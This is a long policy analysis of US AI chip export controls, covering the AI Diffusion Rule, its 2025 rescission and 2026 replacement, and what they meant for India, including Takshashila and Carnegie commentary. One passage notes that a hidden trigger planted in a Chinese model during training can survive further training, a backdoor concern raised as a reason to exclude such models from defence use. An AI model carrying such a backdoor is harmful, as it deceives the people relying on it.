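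*Pathways to AI Sovereignty for India*, another Takshashila Institution post from early 2025, suggests one way to reconcile the two. It defines technological sovereignty as a state's ability to act independently and serve its people, which it says does not require self-sufficiency. A country that is good enough at some part of the AI supply chain can rely on foreign technology, because other countries would hurt themselves by acting against that country. The post recommends funding open-source AI projects, including foreign ones, and working with the European Union, Japan and Australia. It criticises the IndiaAI Mission for spreading its money too thinly, with 44% going to computing capacity.

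By this definition, buying American chips is compatible with autonomy, and Indian companies that use Nvidia's chips depend on Nvidia with or without an authorisation. But the authorisation allowed BIS to inspect an Indian company's records, restrict its customers and revoke its status, while India had no comparable power over an American company. The size of India's market and its engineering workforce might have given it some leverage over time, but neither post explains how India would have used them to get better terms.

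The advice was therefore defensible for a few large data centres whose owners could accept these conditions, but riskier as a national strategy, especially since Sahu and Rao called the authorisation the "cornerstone" of India's chip procurement.

### What New Delhi did before the rescission

The Indian government said little in public at first. On 16 January 2025, unnamed officials told the news agency PTI that ministries including commerce and information technology were "evaluating the impact", according to The Week's *India evaluating impact of proposed US restriction on AI chip export Sources*. In the same report, Ashok Chandak, president of the India Electronics and Semiconductor Association, said he expected little effect in the short term but worried that uncertainty over licences would hold back large projects. He also pointed out that exporters had 120 days to comply, which gave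 the incoming Trump administration time to change the rule. India Seatrade News quoted him as saying that the limit "would soon become a deterrent".

In February, India and France co-chaired the AI Action Summit in Paris. The *Pathways* post welcomed it as a step towards a "third way", because the summit's final statement supported shared resources and technology transfer to developing countries. The summit fit the advice to look for partners beyond Washington, though it did not give India more chips.

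Later that week Narendra Modi met Donald Trump at the White House. On 13 February they announced TRUST (Transforming the Relationship Utilizing Strategic Technology), the successor to iCET. The two governments promised to work with companies on a roadmap to speed up the building of "U.S.-origin AI infrastructure" in India, remove obstacles to financing and powering it, and support new AI models and applications.

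TRUST gave India the kind of bilateral channel that Sahu and Rao had recommended two weeks earlier. But its first goal was American infrastructure, which mainly concerned American cloud companies, while Sahu and Rao had focused on authorisations for Indian ones. There is no sign that India reached an agreement on chip security before the US rescinded the rule, and without one no Indian company could have become a national validated end user.

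The Carnegie India meeting on 10 April took place during a summit co-hosted by India's foreign ministry. Chaudhuri and Mohanty reported general agreement that the rule's security aims were sound but that Washington should revise it in light of TRUST. They recommended basing the caps on a country's population, AI use and "friendliness" to the United States, and simplifying the requirements for companies. Participants also wanted a joint statement supporting open-source models, and many felt strongly that export controls should not apply to open-weight models, which BIS had already exempted.

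These conclusions came from a think tank's meeting and did not commit either government. Some American analysts took a similar view. In May the Carnegie Endowment advised the Trump administration to keep some form of country tiers but to treat major partners such as India, Israel and Poland more favourably.

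## The rescission of May 2025 and the positions that followed

BIS announced on 13 May 2025 that it was rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), it said the rule would have stifled American innovation by burdening companies with new requirements, and would have damaged relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status". The second reason is close to what Kotasthane had called the "bigger story" in January. BIS told its officials not to enforce the rule, and promised a regulation to formalise the rescission and, at some later date, a replacement.

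### Eighteen months to repeal a rule

An agency can't repeal a US regulation by press release, so the rule remained in the regulations. In February 2026 BIS sent the White House a draft that, according to its published plans, would have rescinded parts of the rule and created a "more streamlined framework" for exports. BIS withdrew the draft in March, as Chemical Facility Security News reported in *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). Two months later the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the rule was still legally in effect. Its decision, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), also held that BIS should have submitted its policy of non-enforcement to Congress.

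BIS removed most of the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, including the control on model weights, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule, so chips made in Taiwan for Indian buyers remain under US jurisdiction, though most such sales no longer need a licence.

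### What India gained

In its paper of 20 May 2025, the Takshashila Institution called the repeal good for India's strategic autonomy but expected Washington to keep controlling chip exports. According to the paper, India could have bought enough chips under the rule anyway, so the repeal mainly spared India the indirect disadvantages of Tier 2. The repeal also meant that an Indian company no longer had to open its records to American inspectors to build a very large data centre, a more concrete gain that the paper does not mention.

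In exchange, Indian companies lost a set of written terms. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that month that replacing the rule with bilateral deals would leave Washington with dozens of negotiations and thousands of licensing decisions that it lacked the staff to handle. It predicted either lopsided deals or a logjam. Kotasthane, who had co-signed the May paper, came close to this view in April 2026, noting that Washington had still not finalised a replacement and calling the volatility of US policy "itself a strategic risk" for India.

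### Tinbergen's rule

The May paper credits Kotasthane with an objection from economics. He had argued that the Diffusion Rule broke Tinbergen's rule, named after the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen, which the paper gives as "one policy instrument, one target". More exactly, a government generally needs at least as many independent instruments as it has targets. Suppose that a single instrument, x, affects two targets:

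y₁ = a₁x and y₂ = a₂x

The government can choose x to bring y₁ to the level it wants, but that choice also fixes y₂, which will be right only by luck. A second instrument solves the problem if it affects the two targets in different proportions.

According to the paper, Washington was using export controls to pursue four goals: keeping the American lead in AI, managing security risks, letting American companies sell abroad, and achieving foreign policy aims. If export controls count as one instrument, the AI Diffusion Rule fails Tinbergen's test, which requires at least as many policy instruments as goals.

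But the rule contained several instruments. BIS could use licences and the control on model weights to limit access, security standards for data centres to prevent theft, exemptions to keep sales going, and the offer of a doubled country cap to win assurances from governments like India's. Tinbergen's rule also assumes that a government wants to hit every target exactly. Most governments accept less of one goal to get more of another. The Carnegie Endowment had noted in December 2024 that policymakers can sometimes combine elements of rival AI export strategies, but at other times have to choose between them.

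A weaker form of Kotasthane's objection still holds, because most of the rule's instruments worked by varying access to the same chips and so were not very independent. The country cap, for instance, could win concessions from India only if it was low enough to hurt, but a cap that low would have strained the partnership the United States was trying to build. More licence categories would not have removed that conflict.

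### The case against chip controls

The Takshashila Institution doubted that chip controls would hold back Chinese AI for long. Malaysia's imports of computing equipment had soared after the controls began, and Chinese companies were reportedly the main clients of its data centres. A US congressional committee estimated that China was only about three months behind the US in AI. It accused DeepSeek of training on restricted Nvidia chips and suggested that the company might also have used distillation, in which developers train a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one.

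This evidence shows that the controls leaked. It is much weaker evidence that chips are unimportant, since Chinese companies probably wouldn't have gone to such trouble to get hardware they didn't need. The paper's stronger argument is that, over time, restrictions encourage China to build its own chips and to use the ones it has more efficiently.

The paper also drew a parallel with nuclear weapons, arguing that ideas eventually spread to everyone however hard governments try to contain them. In The Hindu that June, Prasad and colleagues described the Biden administration as treating AI like nuclear technology, according to a summary written for civil service candidates. The comparison supports the case for controls at least as much as the case against them. Eighty years after the first nuclear test, only nine countries, including India, have the weapons. The basic physics is in textbooks,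 but enriched uranium and plutonium are hard to make and relatively easy to control. Advanced chips are the closest equivalent in AI, while trained weights, once published, are harder to contain, like the physics.

### Tracking chips

The paper opposed the Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill in the US Congress that would require advanced chips to report their location. It argued that tracking would add cost and complexity, expose users to surveillance and worry countries friendly to the United States. It objected even more strongly to chips with built-in limits on what they can do, because the limits would restrict harmless uses too and determined users might get around them.

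Some ways of checking a chip's location raise more concern about surveillance than others. One method estimates roughly where a chip is from how quickly it answers a signal from a secure server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within five milliseconds must be within about 500 kilometres of the server, allowing for the return trip. Such a check can confirm that a chip is in India without revealing what it is being used for. A satellite tracker, or a chip that reports its workload, would be far more intrusive.

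Location checks might have served Indian interests. American officials had reason to worry about Indian companies reselling chips to Russia, and buyers that can prove they haven't moved their chips have a better case for looser limits. BIS had already suggested this signal test for companies seeking authorisation under the Diffusion Rule, the route Sahu and Rao had recommended four months earlier. The paper doesn't weigh these benefits against the loss of autonomy.

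As an alternative to controls, it called for "a multilateral consensus based on open standards and voluntary disclosure". It did not say which countries would start this or what would happen to a country that disclosed nothing. Bharath Reddy, who co-wrote the paper, seems to expect little from the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. The Takshashila Institution's *Artificial Intelligence* page lists his September 2026 article for The Indian Express, "US and China are unlikely to limit the development of increasingly capable AI systems".

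### Should India keep buying GPUs?

The paper argued that with the rule gone, Indian companies could buy all the chips they needed, so the government should reconsider its emphasis on sovereign compute and "could focus on other priorities". This does not follow from the rest of the paper, because if India could have bought all the chips it wanted under the rule, the repeal changed little about the need for public purchases.

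It matters more whether start-ups and researchers can afford computing power at market prices, a problem the IndiaAI Mission's subsidies address. The Indian government did not take the advice, and the mission kept adding GPUs. In March 2026, the Indian company Sarvam AI released a language model with 105 billion parameters that it had trained on the mission's computers. Kotasthane called it a significant milestone and the first Indian model of that size trained from scratch. He also cited it as proof that India can develop its own models for sensitive uses.

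The institute's researchers have not dropped the underlying complaint. In October 2026 their colleague Arindam Goswami published "India should stop counting its AI chips and start asking for results" in the Indian Express. The article's criticism is sounder than the May paper's because it applies whether or not Washington restricts exports.

### Progress and the cost of running models

One premise of the May paper was that the preceding months had brought no "massive step changes in intelligence or reasoning". That was a defensible view of the releases of spring 2025, but it was a poor guide to the next eighteen months. In April 2026 Kotasthane discussed Mythos, a model whose ability to find software vulnerabilities had led its developer, Anthropic, to delay its public release. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a central problem in the theory of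 computation open since the late 1970s, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

If chips are the bottleneck in AI development, faster progress makes them more valuable and strengthens the case for controlling them. But Chinese developers have kept up. Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, was about three months behind the best public closed models on 3 December 2026. The research group Epoch AI (2026) found a larger gap in cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

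So Chinese developers still lag by months, as the congressional committee estimated in 2025. This supports the paper's claim that controls on chips alone would not stop Chinese progress. But the lag can't show how far these developers would have got with unlimited chips, and some of them were using American chips in South-East Asia.

The other premise was that AI was shifting from training towards inference, the work of running a finished model, which "does not require as advanced chips". The shift did happen, and a single user can run a modest model on an older chip. But serving large models to millions of people, or running agents for hours at a time, takes enormous computing power, and newer chips do this more cheaply. OpenAI (2026), in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, reported that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. At the Carnegie India meeting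 in April 2025, the American chip executive had made the better forecast, that running agents would increase India's demand for next-generation chips. Growth in inference therefore gives India more reason to care about access to advanced chips.

### Kotasthane's brief of April 2026

Kotasthane's 2026 brief starts from the five-layer model of the AI industry used by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang: energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications. India is strong in applications and has many chip designers, but most of the designs belong to foreign companies. Its data centres have a capacity of about 1.5 gigawatts, roughly a tenth of China's or America's. Kotasthane calls India a "consumer-integrator", a country that buys chips and models from others and builds services on them. Such a country benefits from competition among its suppliers.

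He then argues that when the United States withholds chips from China, Chinese companies put more effort into their own hardware. This takes sales from Nvidia and leaves it less money for research, which weakens India's main supplier. Chinese open-weight models remain available either way, because anyone can run them on American hardware.

Two facts complicate this argument. Demand for Nvidia's chips has exceeded supply in recent years, so sales to China may leave Indian buyers waiting longer. China has also pursued its own chips even when the United States was willing to sell. Kotasthane himself reports that the United States let Nvidia resume sales of its weaker H20 chip in July 2025, that Chinese officials told companies to stop buying it, and that by August Nvidia was asking suppliers to suspend production.

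His main proposal for securing chips is that India use Pax Silica, the US-led group on chip supply chains that it joined in February 2026, to negotiate for guaranteed computing capacity and access to models on predictable terms. He warns that membership alone guarantees neither. The warning was justified, because Singapore, which joined before India, was among the five countries that lost easy access to American chips that November.

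To show why India needs such guarantees, Kotasthane cites the Diffusion Rule, which he describes as capping India's imports at 50,000 H100-equivalents. Sahu and Rao had disputed that reading. Kotasthane could have shown that supply was unpredictable without the figure, because Washington had imposed a worldwide licensing system, abandoned it four months later and failed to replace it over the next year.

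Kotasthane also wants India to fund software that lets developers switch between different companies' chips. Most developers write AI models in a framework such as PyTorch, and a lower layer of software translates their instructions for a particular processor. For Nvidia's chips, that layer is CUDA. Open projects such as TVM and MLIR aim to do the same job for many kinds of chip, and he argues that supporting them would cost little compared with subsidising factories.

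This would reduce India's dependence on Nvidia much more than its dependence on the US government. The main alternatives, from AMD, Google, Amazon and Intel, are American too, and Kotasthane rules out Huawei's chips on security grounds. Even an advanced chip designed in India would fall under US export law if TSMC made it. He also urges the government to support Indian chip designers, but that will take much longer.

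Kotasthane advises India to use American proprietary models where they are best, Chinese open-weight models where they are useful, and Indian models where depending on foreign models is unacceptable. He thinks further training can remove censorship and other unwanted behaviour from a Chinese model well enough for commercial use. He excludes defence and intelligence uses because a hidden trigger planted during the original training can survive further training.

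The small gap between Chinese and American models supports the advice, but India can't count on China to keep publishing its best models. By October 2026 the Takshashila Institution's researchers were writing about Chinese curbs on AI exports. Reddy called Beijing's order "a switch, not a wall" in the title of an Indian Express article, while Goswami titled a blog post "You cannot embargo a download". Both can be right, because India keeps the models it has already downloaded but Beijing may be able to hold back the next ones. Reddy and Kotasthane returned to the wider subject that month in "Narratives and Chokepoints in AI Geopolitics".

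### American controls after the rescission

Prasad and colleagues correctly predicted in The Hindu that controls would persist "albeit in different forms". But the prediction was vague enough to fit many outcomes, and the US government also relaxed some controls.

On the day it announced the rescission, BIS issued guidance on the risks of using Huawei's Ascend chips, the consequences of letting Chinese models train or run on American chips, and the signs that a buyer might be diverting chips. In September 2025 it applied its restrictions on blacklisted companies to their affiliates as well. It suspended that measure in November, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension until 10 January 2027.

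In January 2026 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers for a 25% surcharge, and BIS changed its licensing policy in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). That spring Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) called Washington's recent policy "inconsistent and mercurial". On 31 May BIS reminded exporters that since 2023 they had needed a licence to send advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026).

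Chinese companies could still rent chips abroad because BIS had held since 2009 that selling computing power over the internet was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The November 2026 rule, which also repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, narrowed this gap. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop buyers from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

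BIS did this partly by requiring licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, though it exempted American-owned buyers. According to the Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), the restrictions were likely to hurt Chinese companies that train models in data centres in those countries.

India is not one of the five, nor is it in any of the three country groups for which BIS restored older licence requirements. It is therefore better placed than Singapore, which was also in Tier 2. India might attract some data centres that would otherwise have gone to South-East Asia, though the exemption gives American cloud companies little reason to move.

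Another part of the rule applies worldwide. According to Morrison Foerster, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre providing more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another arms-embargoed country. In H100s, that is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

The same threshold is equivalent to about 330 B200s. An Indian data centre that rented 1,000 H100s to the local subsidiary of a Chinese phone maker would exceed it, even if the subsidiary's staff and customers were all in India. BIS combines the capacity of data centres that are linked and share work, so an operator could not avoid the rule by splitting the contract between Mumbai and Chennai. Operators already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

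Few Indian data centres are likely to have Chinese customers on this scale, so the immediate effect on India is probably small. The speed of the change is more worrying for Indian buyers. BIS put the rule on public display on 16 November and brought it into force three days later without first taking comments. It will accept comments until 19 January 2027.
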